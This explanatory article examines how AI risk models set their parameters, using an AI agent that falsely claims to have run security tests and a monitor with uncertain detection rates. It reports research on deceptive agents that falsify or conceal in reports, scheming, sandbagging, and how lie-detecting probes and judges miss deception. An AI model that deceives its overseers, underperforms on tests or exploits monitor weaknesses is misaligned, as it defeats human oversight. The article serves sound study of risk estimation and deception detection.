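# Guessed and measured parameters in AI risk models, and how far to trust their uncertainty ranges

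## The numbers in an AI risk model

An AI risk model describes a chain of events leading from a property of an AI system to a harm, and assigns a number, called a parameter, to each step. The property might be skill at writing malicious code or a tendency to mislead human supervisors, and the harm might be stolen money or lost lives. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into building the scenario and estimating its likelihood and damage, and argues that either half is of little use without the other. Some parameters come from data and many come from somebody's judgment, and a reader who sees only the final estimate cannot tell which are which.

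The method is older than AI risk models. Kaplan and Garrick wrote *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981) when nuclear reactor safety studies were new and controversial. The paper reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens?

### From a chain of events to a figure

The simplest way to combine the answers is to multiply them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk as a product of three terms:

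risk per year = (how often the chain starts in a year) × (probability that it runs to the end) × (harm if it does)

The middle term is usually a product as well. The probability that a chain of *k* steps succeeds is *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ, where *p*ᵢ is the probability that step *i* succeeds once the earlier steps have succeeded. For deliberate misuse, Murray and colleagues also split the first term into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year, because AI could draw new people into crime and also help existing criminals work faster.

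Suppose a company lets an AI agent write software, and twenty times a year the agent claims to have run a security test that it skipped. A monitor (a second program that reads the agent's reports) misses 70 percent of these false claims, and a human reviewer misses half of those that get past the monitor. One in ten of the false claims that get past both leads to a break-in, which costs $1 million. The expected number of break-ins is therefore 20 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.7 a year, for an expected annual loss of $700,000.

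The 30 percent is a detection rate, the share of deceptive outputs that a detector flags. It is illustrative and comes from no experiment, but many models include numbers like it. In one of Touzet and colleagues' sample scenarios, a disinformation campaign succeeds partly because human overseers fail to spot the fakes. In another, the course of a phishing attack depends on whether existing defences notice it. In a third, an AI system has learned to trick its human reviewers, and Touzet and colleagues rate the chance of detection "extremely low", reasoning that deception is by definition not obvious. A 30 percent detection rate would be fairly optimistic for that scenario.

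The model multiplies by the miss rate, which is one minus the detection rate, so a rough guess of the detection rate is good enough for a poor detector, but for a very good one a few percentage points can change the expected loss tenfold. If the guess is 30 percent and the true rate is 3 percent, the guess is too high by a factor of ten, yet correcting it only raises the expected loss from $700,000 to $970,000. At 90 percent detection the expected loss is $100,000, and at 99 percent it is $10,000.

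It also matters what the 30 percent is a percentage of. In the example it is a share of individual false claims. If an agent makes ten of them, and the monitor has an independent 30 percent chance of catching each, the chance of catching at least one is 97 percent. A modeller who wants to know whether the company ever finds out that its agent deceives people needs the 97. (Independence is a generous assumption here, because a monitor that is blind to one sort of lie may miss all ten.)

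Kaplan and Garrick disliked reducing risk to a single number, probability times damage. A 0.7 chance of losing $1 million and a 0.0007 chance of losing $1 billion have the same expected loss, but few people would regard them as the same risk. Kaplan and Garrick preferred a curve that gives, for every level of damage, the probability of damage at least that large. The curve still depends on the same parameters, though, so the same doubts apply to it.

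### Four grades of support

Parameters differ in how well they are supported, and the weakest support is one person's guess. Murray and colleagues published an example. In one of their scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small firm, the attacker has to get code to run on the firm's machines. The team put the chance of success at 50 percent, with a range from 20 to 90, and warned that the source material was weak. They then tested their review process by replacing three of the scenario's twelve estimates with false ones, raising this one to 85 percent. They sent all twelve to an outside expert and warned him that some might be false. He found the figures for this step a little high and suggested "Maybe 40%, 60%, 80%?" instead.

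The team counted this as a success because his 60 was closer to their 50 than to the planted 85. It was a mild success, since there was only one reviewer, he knew to look for errors, and having just read the number 85 may well have pulled his answer upwards. The written rationales for the honest and doctored versions both cited the same statistic, that 6 percent of security alerts concerned suspicious scripts, to support 50 percent in one and 85 percent in the other. Both figures were still guesses, even though the 6 percent was measured.

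Expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting numbers and ranges from several experts, is a step up. For the companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the same research group at SaferAI asked nine cybersecurity experts how much AI would help attackers in one scenario. A panel can cancel out individual quirks and shows how far informed people disagree, but it adds no observations of the quantity being estimated.

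A proxy adds data to the estimate of a parameter, but the data measure something else. Murray and colleagues use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks for AI systems. They ask an expert how likely a criminal group would be to complete a step of the attack with help from a hypothetical model that can reliably solve a given hacking puzzle but nothing harder. Anyone can then run a real model on the benchmark and use the result to find a value for the parameter. The benchmark score is measured, but the link between the score and the group's chance of success is still an opinion, which is easy to forget when the score is quoted to one decimal place.

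The strongest support for a parameter is a measurement of the same quantity used in the risk model. To measure a detection rate, someone runs the detector on outputs known to be deceptive and counts how many it flags. If it flags 300 out of 1,000, the rate is 30 percent. Researchers have made such counts for lies they deliberately induced in AI models. The result is a measurement of the detection rate for induced lies, but only a proxy for the rate when a deployed model deceives people unprompted. The grade therefore depends on the question as much as on the number. Either way, the parameter is grounded, meaning that it rests on data about the quantity itself or about a stated proxy.

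### Why so much rests on judgment

Nuclear engineers can estimate how often a turbine will shut down unexpectedly by combining the plant's own record with those of similar turbines elsewhere. AI risk modellers mostly lack equivalent data. Murray and colleagues judged in 2025 that reports of AI incidents were too scarce for quantitative analysis, and that the existing ones might be a poor guide to newer models. Even the results of careful experiments become outdated, because AI models change much more from year to year than turbines do. Good crime statistics are also hard to use, because attacks and AI capabilities change together, which makes it difficult to tell which level of capability caused which change in attacks.

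Engineers cannot work out a modern AI system's failure rate from its design, because they fit the system to data instead of assembling it from parts with known failure rates. Touzet and colleagues point out that the system's behaviour in a laboratory also may not carry over to other settings. The worst harms have no record because they have not happened, though their absence provides a little evidence. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper bound on how frequent such attacks can be.

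Kaplan and Garrick thought there was no alternative to using numbers when data are scarce, and described probability as "the science of handling the lack of data". Murray and colleagues add that a numerical prediction can turn out wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, its makers have to re-examine it, whereas a prediction of "significant" damage is hard to prove wrong. This is a good argument for quantifying ransomware risk, because ransomware causes losses every year, but it is much weaker for a catastrophe that nobody expects to observe even once. Touzet and colleagues, who favour quantification, also warn that people give too much weight to figures that look precise.

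### Ranges and hit rates

A modeller can enter a parameter as a point estimate, a single best value such as 30 percent, or can put a range around it. A 90 percent range is one that the modeller expects to contain the true value nine times in ten. For the monitor in the example, the range might be 10 to 60 percent, which gives an expected loss from $900,000 down to $400,000.

Any one range either contains the true value or does not, so "nine times in ten" only has a meaning over many ranges. Suppose an analyst writes down 90 percent ranges for 20 different parameters and later learns all the true values. She should expect about 18 hits, meaning ranges that contain the true value. If she gets only 12, her hit rate is 60 percent. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and hit rate, and hers is poor. She is overconfident, which in practice usually means that she drew her ranges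 too narrow. If hits are independent of one another, a perfectly calibrated analyst would score 16 or fewer about 13 percent of the time by chance, so a score of 16 would prove little. She would score 12 or fewer less than once in a thousand trials.

An overconfident range leaves out extreme values that could change a decision. If a realistic range for the monitor's detection rate had been 2 to 95 percent, the expected loss could be anywhere from $980,000 down to $50,000, and the company might decide differently about whether to buy a better monitor. A range of 0 to 100 percent always contains the true detection rate, but it is useless because it rules nothing out.

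Murray and colleagues also use language models as stand-ins for human experts, and they try to correct for overconfidence by including the sentence "Historically you have been overconfident" in the prompt. This may widen the ranges, but only a comparison with known answers could show whether the widened ranges contain the truth nine times in ten.

### Randomness and ignorance

Kaplan and Garrick asked what the probability of heads is on a coin's next toss, and what share of 10,000 tosses would be heads. Even when everyone knows the coin is fair, no amount of study will help them predict the next toss. This uncertainty is randomness, or aleatory uncertainty. Not knowing whether the coin is fair is ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks as people observe more tosses.

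The number of lies the monitor catches is uncertain because of both randomness and ignorance of its detection rate. If the rate is exactly 30 percent and the monitor faces 1,000 independent lies, randomness alone means it will catch between about 276 and 324 of them nine times in ten. If nobody knows the rate, but 10 to 60 percent is a fair range for it, the monitor could catch anywhere from about 100 to 600. Randomness mostly averages out over many events, but ignorance of the rate doesn't average out at all. With only ten lies, randomness matters more, and a monitor with a true rate of 30 percent will catch none of them about 3 percent of the time.

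The ranges in Murray and colleagues' paper cover only the experts' uncertainty about an average, and leave out how much individual attacks differ from one another. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this probably understates the total risk where a few enormous events cause most of the harm.

The boundary between randomness and ignorance can shift. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) gives the example of wind speed, which modellers may treat as random only because they lack fine enough measurements or enough computing power. The lies a monitor misses may likewise seem random until somebody notices that they are all in the middle of long reports.

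### When the chain itself is wrong

All of this assumes that the model has the right chain of events. If the company's human reviewer reads only the reports that the monitor has flagged, the reviewer never sees the false claims that the monitor misses. With the detection rate still at 30 percent, the expected loss is then 20 × 0.7 × 0.1 × $1 million, or $1.4 million. The original model gives a loss of only $1 million even if the monitor catches nothing, so no range on the detection rate could have produced the correct figure.

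This is structural uncertainty, as opposed to uncertainty about a parameter. In its guidance for reactor risk studies, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls it model uncertainty, and applies the term where there are several ways to model something and none is clearly more correct. It generally advises trying the alternatives and seeing how much the result changes. The NRC also admits that the line between the two kinds of uncertainty is blurred. In the company's case, a modeller can turn the first chain into the second just by changing the reviewer's miss rate from 50 to 100 percent. In practice, though, someone who puts a range around 50 percent is thinking about a tired reviewer, not one who never sees the report.

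The NRC uses a separate term, "completeness uncertainty", for whatever the model leaves out, such as an agent that switches the monitor off. Kaplan and Garrick proposed handling omissions with an extra category called "other", which gets its own probability like any other scenario. The evidence for that probability is that nothing in the category has happened yet. This is some evidence after decades of running similar reactors, but much weaker evidence for a kind of AI system that has existed for six months. Murray and colleagues say that a model like theirs would normally include a term for pathways nobody has thought of, and that they set it to zero for simplicity.

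They are more worried about an error that would affect all their scenarios together. Their estimates assume that tests show what AI models can do. If the testers did not try hard enough, or if a model deliberately underperformed (sandbagging), every estimate that relies on those tests would be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of such a failure would outweigh every other parameter if it were included explicitly in the risk model. Estimating that probability would require, among other things, a figure for how often testers catch a model that is deceiving them.

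## Making a rough estimate

An analyst who needs a detection rate quickly and has no measurements will usually estimate one from memory. The result is an order-of-magnitude guess, which she hopes is right to within a factor of about ten. That can be close enough to be useful for the number of cyberattacks in a year, but it often isn't for a detection rate, since "30 percent, within a factor of ten" covers everything from 3 percent to 100 percent. She can narrow the range by looking for similar cases, setting upper and lower bounds, or splitting the estimate into parts.

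### Similar cases

Suppose she remembers that her company's human code reviewers catch about a quarter of the faults that managers plant to test them, and that its spam filter catches 95 percent of spam. She decides that the monitor that reads an AI agent's reports is more like the reviewers than the filter, because spam is usually easy to recognize, while a false claim to have run a security test looks just like a true one. So she starts at 25 percent, adds a little because fatigue doesn't affect the monitor, and writes down 30 percent.

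Forecasters call the group of past cases behind such an estimate a reference class. A car insurer's might be all the drivers in one city. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, point out that there is never one clearly correct class, and that how much this matters depends on the subject. For car accidents, they suggest, a different dataset might change the estimate by 20 percent, which an insurer can tolerate. Choosing a class is harder for political events. They quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on Greece's possible exit from the euro in 2015, which a forecaster could treat as a failed negotiation, as a country leaving an international agreement or as a forced currency conversion. They think the method fails for human extinction caused by AI. People have tried animal extinctions and the industrial revolution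 as reference classes, but neither is evidence of whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A monitor's detection rate is much easier to estimate than the probability of extinction, because monitors exist and people can observe them. Even so, comparing the monitor to reviewers gave 25 percent, while comparing it to a spam filter gave 95 percent, and the analyst chose between them based on one argument about what lies look like. If she reports only her estimate of 30 percent, readers won't know that the other comparison was available.

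### A low and a high figure

People who have no idea what a number is can often still rule out some values. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) gives the example of the yearly circulation of a proposed magazine about raising exotic animals. Most people would say they didn't know, but they would probably put it between 1,000 and 100 million.

The next step is to find the middle of the range, using either the ordinary mean or the geometric mean. The ordinary mean of 1,000 and 100 million is about 50 million, which is three times the circulation that MacGregor and Armstrong give for *TV Guide*. The geometric mean, the square root of the two numbers multiplied together, is about 316,000. This is the middle in terms of factors, 316 times the low figure and 1/316 of the high one, and it is a much more believable readership for a magazine about llamas.

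Now suppose the analyst is sure only that her monitor catches between 10 and 90 percent of false claims. The geometric mean of those bounds is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3, so she would estimate that it catches 30 percent. But the miss rate also lies between 10 and 90 percent, and if she took the geometric mean of that range instead, she would estimate that the monitor misses 30 percent and catches 70 percent. The company's risk model gives an expected annual loss of $700,000 with the first estimate and $300,000 with the second, although both are based on the same information.

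The ordinary mean and the geometric mean of the odds both avoid this contradiction. The ordinary mean gives 50 percent whether she starts with detections or misses. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, *p*/(1 − *p*), so 10 percent corresponds to odds of 1/9 and 90 percent to odds of 9. The geometric mean of 1/9 and 9 is 1, which corresponds to 50 percent. Switching from detections to misses inverts each of the odds and therefore their geometric mean, so both starting points give the same detection probability.

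The three methods differ more clearly with other brackets. Each row below gives the detection rate implied by one way of stating the analyst's belief.

| Belief about the monitor | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects 10 to 90% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| The same, stated as misses 10 to 90% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Detects 10 to 60% | 35% | 24% | 29% |
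| The same, stated as misses 40 to 90% | 35% | 40% | 29% |
| Detects 0.1 to 10% | 5.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| The same, stated as misses 90 to 99.9% | 5.1% | 5.2% | 1.0% |

The ordinary mean is consistent, but when the probabilities are small, the lower bound barely affects it. If the analyst lowered her 0.1 percent to one in a million, the ordinary mean would only move from 5.1 to 5.0 percent. The geometric mean of the odds depends on both bounds, so it works better for a probability that might be anywhere between nearly 0 and nearly 1. For small probabilities, odds and probabilities are almost equal, so the plain geometric mean is a shortcut that gives nearly the same result.

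The plain geometric mean suits counts and costs that could span several orders of magnitude. A cost has no equivalent of the miss rate, so the contradiction can't arise. If a break-in might cost anything from $10,000 to $100 million, the geometric mean is $1 million, the figure in the company's model. But the formula for expected loss needs an average, and a few very expensive break-ins can pull the average far above this middle value. If the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve, and $10,000 and $100 million mark the ends of the 90 percent range, the average cost is about $50 million.

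On the odds scale, the midpoint of a 10 to 90 percent bracket is 50 percent, so that bracket can't justify a guess of 30 percent. A bracket of 10 to 60 percent can, but only if the analyst has some reason, apart from the arithmetic, to believe that the monitor catches no more than 60 percent.

### Splitting the quantity into parts

The analyst might instead reason that the monitor catches a false claim only if the agent's log contains a trace of the skipped test, the monitor reads that part of the log, and it recognises the trace. If she gives these steps probabilities of 80, 60 and 60 percent, the product is 29 percent. This estimate depends on three guesses, although it looks better informed than a single guess of 30 percent.

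Errors in the parts may cancel out or compound. MacGregor and Armstrong note that if two parts are each 20 percent too high, their product is 44 percent too high. If all three of the analyst's figures were too low by the same proportion, the true detection rate would be about 50 percent.

To find out when splitting helps, MacGregor and Armstrong recruited 280 people through the University of Oregon's daily newspaper and asked them ten questions with known answers. Some people, chosen at random, estimated each answer directly, and the others estimated parts that the researchers had picked. The researchers measured error as a factor, so an estimate of either half or double the true value has an error of 2.

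Six of the answers ran into the millions or billions, and splitting the question into parts improved the estimates for five of them. Direct estimates of the number of car accidents in the United States each year were off by a factor of 93 on average, and split estimates by a factor of 1.9. For the world's wheat harvest, the error factor fell from 46 to 6.9. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain across the six questions as roughly 20-fold, but they got that figure by subtracting one error factor from the other. Dividing them gives a median improvement of about fourfold.

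Splitting a question into parts did much worse on the four questions with small answers, increasing the error on three of them. People who directly estimated yearly immigration from Argentina to the United States (2,800) were off by a factor of 4.9, and those who split the question were off by a factor of 47. The second group disagreed as much about each part as the first did about the whole answer, and their errors in the parts were not independent.

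A detection rate is between 0 and 1, and a guess such as 30 percent has no long string of zeros to lose track of, so the experiment gives little reason to expect that splitting would improve it. Splitting might help with a tiny probability. MacGregor and Armstrong say the yearly chance of dying of botulism, which they put at 1 in 100 million, could count as extreme, but they included no such question.

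Their volunteers also had help that an AI risk modeller lacks, because the researchers chose the parts carefully and knew the right answers. The chance that a monitor recognises a lie when it reads one is about as hard to guess as the detection rate itself. Splitting the estimate is still useful for showing what to check. The company can search its logs to see whether skipped tests leave a trace, which would replace one of the three guesses with a count.

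### A published example

Longterm Wiki's *Scheming Likelihood Assessment*, last edited in February 2026, splits a much bigger question in the same way. "Scheming" here means that an AI system strategically deceives people during training so that they don't modify it, and it can pursue its own aims later. The page multiplies four probabilities:

P(scheming) = P(misaligned) × P(aware | misaligned) × P(useful | aware) × P(feasible | useful)

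The vertical bar means "given". The terms are the probabilities that the system has goals its makers didn't intend (40 to 80 percent), that it understands its own situation (60 to 95 percent), that scheming would serve its goals (30 to 70 percent), and that it could get away with scheming (40 to 80 percent). These ranges are the page's estimates for current systems.

Multiplying the low ends of the four ranges gives 2.9 percent, and multiplying the high ends gives 43 percent. The page's headline figure for current systems is 1.7 percent, which is below the lowest value its inputs allow. Even with the first three terms at their minimums, the chance that scheming is feasible would have to be about 24 percent to produce 1.7 percent, but its stated range starts at 40 percent.

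By contrast, the headline estimate for superhuman systems, 51.7 percent, is slightly too high for its inputs. The high ends of the future estimates, which the page lists in a separate column, multiply to 51.5 percent. A "pessimistic scenario" of 80 percent is far above that maximum. These tests are also lenient, because they multiply ranges end to end. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, warn that this overstates the uncertainty, since several extreme values rarely occur together. Numbers outside even this exaggerated range can't have come from the inputs beside them.

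Perhaps the headline figures came from a set of single values that the page doesn't show. Its to-do list includes eight unfilled placeholders under "Quantitative Analysis" and six under "Limitations". The sensitivity analysis doesn't match the inputs either. It varies feasibility by a factor of three across scenarios and misalignment by a factor of 1.5, but the inputs give both the same range for current systems, 40 to 80 percent, a factor of two.

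The page also has a table of research progress, which lists "10-30% detection" as the current capability of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model, and projects 40 to 70 percent within five years. Neither range has a citation. It is also unclear whether the 10 to 30 percent is a share of lies or of deceptive models, and how many honest outputs the method would wrongly flag. A modeller who needs a detection rate for the monitor could copy the top of the range, cite the page and appear to have a source for 30 percent.

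Language models write the wiki. Its creator calls the project early and experimental, and has warned that a percentage without a citation may well be a guess by Anthropic's model Claude. Such a guess isn't necessarily worse than a person's, but either should come with its reasoning. The page cites Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* experiments, in which models with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour kept that behaviour through safety training, as grounds for raising the feasibility estimate "by 15-20%". That would raise an estimate of 40 percent to between 46 and 48 percent if the increase is relative, or to between 55 and 60 percent if it is in percentage points. The page doesn't explain why the experiments would justify either increase.

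Unlike many people who publish a probability of disaster, Longterm Wiki also publishes the formula and the ranges behind it, so anyone with a calculator can quickly find the mistake.

### How rough estimates compare with other methods

Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of existential hazard, including asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war. About 45 percent of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on someone's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. The review dates from 2020, before most of the current work on AI risk models.

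Three people informally graded each method on rigour, treatment of uncertainty, usefulness and ease of use, so the grades are themselves opinions. Relying on one person's opinion scored low to medium for rigour, very low for treatment of uncertainty, low for usefulness and high for ease of use, which probably explains why the method is popular. Simple models that extrapolate from historical data or multiply a few probabilities were just as easy to use and scored low on everything else. Structured ways of questioning experts scored higher on rigour but take more work.

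One piece of evidence against simple multiplication is a dispute about influenza research. Some laboratories alter flu viruses in ways that could make them more dangerous. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the chance that this work would start a pandemic, and so did Fouchier. Both estimates used the same simple model, which combines the probability of a laboratory infection with the probability of a biosecurity failure, but they differed by a factor of more than ten million. Since the model was the same, the gap must have come from the numbers put into it.

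Beard and colleagues also found that people often give a precise figure and then hedge it in vague language, when they could have stated a range and their reasoning with little extra effort. They attribute this to concern for reputation, since an expert who admits uncertainty looks less credible and one who shows the reasoning gives critics something to attack.

### Whether to write the number down

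Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments should disregard guessed probabilities of AI extinction altogether. They ask how seriously anyone would take them if they announced an 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years. People would want evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people often don't ask for it when given a probability of extinction, because they associate numbers with the careful methods that usually produce them. Their objection is limited to public policy. A government that restricts the open release of AI models, for instance, burdens people who may reject the forecast, and it owes them an explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help private companies, so their objection doesn't rule out guesses by the company with the monitor.

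They dispute whether these particular probabilities are any good. They don't object in principle to putting a probability on an event that can happen only once, and they largely agree with the writer Scott Alexander's defense of the practice.

Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) spent months trying to change each other's minds. The experts' median probability of extinction through AI by 2100 was 3 percent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent. Few people changed their minds, and their written reasons were mostly speculation, with no quantitative models behind them. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise that the estimate of an expert at the 75th percentile, 12 percent, was at least a hundred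 times higher than that of a superforecaster at the 25th. That comparison uses opposite ends of the two groups, but even the medians differ by a factor of eight, which is too much for setting a budget. The estimates are still enough to refute the claim that most of these experts expected extinction, which would be hard to disprove without them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that numbers communicate badly. Their example is Lina Khan, who as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of AI doom at only 15 percent, about a thousand times what they would consider optimistic. The example supports using numbers at least as well, because if Khan had said that the risk was low, nobody would have discovered how different her idea of "low" was from theirs. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and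 Zeckhauser ran survey experiments with national security professionals, and their results for decision makers went against the conventional wisdom that precise probabilities are harmful. Those results may not carry over to human extinction, where nobody has any experience to compare the number with.

A written guess can also settle a decision that a vague one leaves open. Suppose a better monitor would catch 80 percent of false claims and cost the company an extra $150,000 a year. If the present monitor catches 30 percent, the new one reduces the expected annual loss from $700,000 to $200,000. If the present one catches 60 percent, the new one saves only $200,000, but that still covers the extra cost. So if the rest of the model is right, the company should buy the new monitor anywhere in the range from 10 to 60 percent, and it doesn't need to know whether 30 was a good guess. A single number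 would not have shown this. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* recommends going beyond probability altogether in some cases where ignorance matters more than randomness.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that published probabilities of extinction are probably too high. They reason that people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about catastrophe are more likely to take up forecasting. This is plausible, but estimates can also be biased downwards. Beard and colleagues mention that Hellman, who estimated the risk of nuclear war, openly selected his evidence to avoid seeming alarmist.

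They also blame a common scoring rule, the logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. They say an unsure forecaster should therefore report the high end of her range. In a footnote, they say more accurately that she should report the average of the probabilities she considers possible. If she thinks one in ten and one in ten thousand are equally likely to be right, the average is about 5 percent and the geometric mean is 0.3 percent. An expected-loss calculation requires the 5 percent figure, even though it looks inflated next to 0.3 percent.

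Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons why estimates might be too low, on the grounds that the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict AI development. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't make low estimates more reliable than high ones. A reader commented under the essay that uncertainty applies in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk is also a probability judgment with no reference class.

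Their most technical argument is that nobody can tell who is good at estimating rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never forecasts below 1 percent. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the first to have a 95 percent chance of scoring better under the logarithmic rule, and about a trillion under another common rule, the Brier score.

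Those figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answer the same ones, luck affects them equally wherever they agree, and about 100,000 forecasts are enough with the logarithmic score. (For a floor of ε, the better forecaster's advantage per question has a mean of about ε²/4 and a variance of about the same size, so the number of forecasts needed is roughly 1.645² divided by ε²/4.) If the organisers ask only about events with a true probability below 1 percent, about 1,000 forecasts are enough. But there aren't 1,000 events similar to AI extinction to ask about, so the missing reference class is again the problem.

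None of this applies to the analyst's 30 percent, which she can check by running the monitor on reports she knows to be false.

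## Measuring how often AI deception is detected

To check her guess of 30 percent, the analyst could take 100 of the AI agent's reports, add to each a claim about a security test that never took place, and count how many the monitor flags. A count of 30 would match her guess, but only for one monitor, at one setting, catching lies that she wrote herself. She still wouldn't know whether the agent's own lies are as easy to spot, or how many honest reports the monitor would flag.

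### What the percentage describes

"Deception" covers several kinds of behaviour. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI models everyday tasks in a set of simulated apps and checked each agent's report against a log of what it had done. They distinguish falsification (an explicit claim that the log contradicts), concealment (leaving out an important fact that the agent already knew) and equivocation (evasive wording about a known problem). In one task, the agent had to forward a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user about the problem. Another created a text file with the original filename, reported that it had sent the printable label, and received a higher task-completion score than the first agent.

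The company's agent falsifies when it claims to have run a test that it skipped. If it leaves the test out of a report that looks complete, it conceals, and a monitor that checks only for false statements won't flag the omission. The detection rate could be 30 percent for false claims and close to zero for omissions.

Many researchers aim only to detect lies. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false. This definition excludes honest mistakes and doesn't require an intention to mislead.

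Detectors also differ in whether they score a single answer or a whole run of work. The runs in *AgentDecept* averaged 16 turns. If a detector flags a run whenever any turn looks suspicious, and has an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm at each turn, it will flag about 15 percent of honest runs. The chance of catching one lie is also different from the chance of exposing a deceptive model.

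The same method can work on one AI model and fail on another. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones. Probes are small classifiers that use the numbers a model computes internally (its activations) instead of its words. They did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion weights, but were right about 90 percent of the time on a reasoning model with 7 billion. Boxo and colleagues obtained the deceptive arguments by asking the models to argue for wrong answers to exam questions, and they concede that this may not capture true deception. Anyone who quotes the 90 percent figure should mention both the model and the exam questions.

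### False alarms

Suppose the company's agent files 20,000 reports a year, of which 20 contain a false claim, or one in 1,000. At a 30 percent detection rate the monitor catches 6 of them. If it also flags 1 percent of the honest reports, that adds about 200 false alarms, so only 6 of its 206 flags, or about 3 percent, are lies. In general, with a detection rate *d*, a false positive rate *f* and a share *b* of outputs that are lies:

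share of flags that are lies = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Doubling the detection rate to 60 percent raises this share only to 6 percent, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1 percent raises it to 23 percent. The company's risk model has no term for false alarms, and it assumes that a lie is harmless once the monitor flags it. But reviewers have to open 33 false alarms for each lie, and after a few months they may read the flagged reports less carefully.

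A false positive rate of 1 percent is also fairly hard to achieve. When Wang and colleagues ran their detectors on ordinary chatbot answers, most of the detectors flagged around 5 percent of the answers. Some of those flags pointed to real errors, so not all were false positives. Still, if 5 percent of the company's reports were flagged, it would have about 1,000 flagged reports a year.

Most detectors give each answer a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which an answer counts as a lie. A lower threshold catches more lies but also flags more honest answers. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

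A risk model can't use an AUROC directly, but modelers can convert the AUROC into a detection rate if the scores for lies and for honest answers both follow bell curves of the same width.

| AUROC | Lies caught at 1% false positives | Lies caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6% | 18% |
| 0.75 | 8% | 24% |
| 0.82 | 15% | 36% |
| 0.88 | 25% | 51% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.98 | 72% | 90% |

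Wang and colleagues got an average AUROC of 0.82 by asking a model whether its own statements were false, and 0.88 with their best method. But at a 1 percent false positive rate, the two methods had detection rates of only 15 and 25 percent.

Real scores don't always follow bell curves. One of Zhang and colleagues' probes had an AUROC of 0.979, which should mean that it catches about 71 percent of deceptive runs at a false positive rate of 1 percent, but it caught only 18.9 percent. At 2 percent false positives, it caught 56.8 percent. The table is useful for judging whether a claim is plausible, but a modeller who needs a detection rate should look for one measured at a stated false positive rate.

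### Prompted lies and trained lies

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four detectors for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. One is a judge, a language model that reads the whole exchange, including the chain of thought (the reasoning that some models write out before answering), and grades from 0 to 10 how confident it is that the answer is a lie. The other three don't read the reasoning:

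- The Apollo probe reads the model's activations while it gives its answer.
- The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether it just lied, and reads its activations as it says yes or no.
- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the lie, and looks for a pattern in how strongly the model leans towards yes.

They first tested the detectors on prompted lies from 31 models. Each model answered trivia questions under instructions that encouraged either honesty or lying, and the team kept only questions that the model got right under neutral instructions. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of honest answers left unflagged. A score of 0.5 is chance. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, but results still varied widely, with the judge's scores ranging from 0.52 to 0.99.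 The judge scored only 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who introduced the Apollo probe in 2025, reported that it caught at least 96 percent of lies at a false positive rate of 1 percent. Cooney and colleagues also tried to reproduce this result, but could match it only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The correct method is to average the probe's scores over each honest answer, then set the threshold so that 1 percent of these averages exceed it. The code instead pooled the scores of all the individual tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) and set the threshold at the top 1 percent of those, which gave long answers more weight than short ones.

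Correcting the probe's threshold lowered its detection rate on a role-playing test from 96 to 73.2 percent, which raised its miss rate from 4 to 26.8 percent. In the company's risk model, that increases the expected annual loss from $40,000 to $268,000.

Prompted lies come from models that are following instructions, but many people worry more about a model that has learned in training to lie. To imitate this, Cooney and colleagues built 13 model organisms, which are models that researchers train to show a known bad behaviour so that they can try tests on it. One had learned to treat every user as a woman. It used feminine forms when translating a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, but denied having any information about the user's gender when asked directly. Others invented academic citations or deliberately failed maths questions in English.

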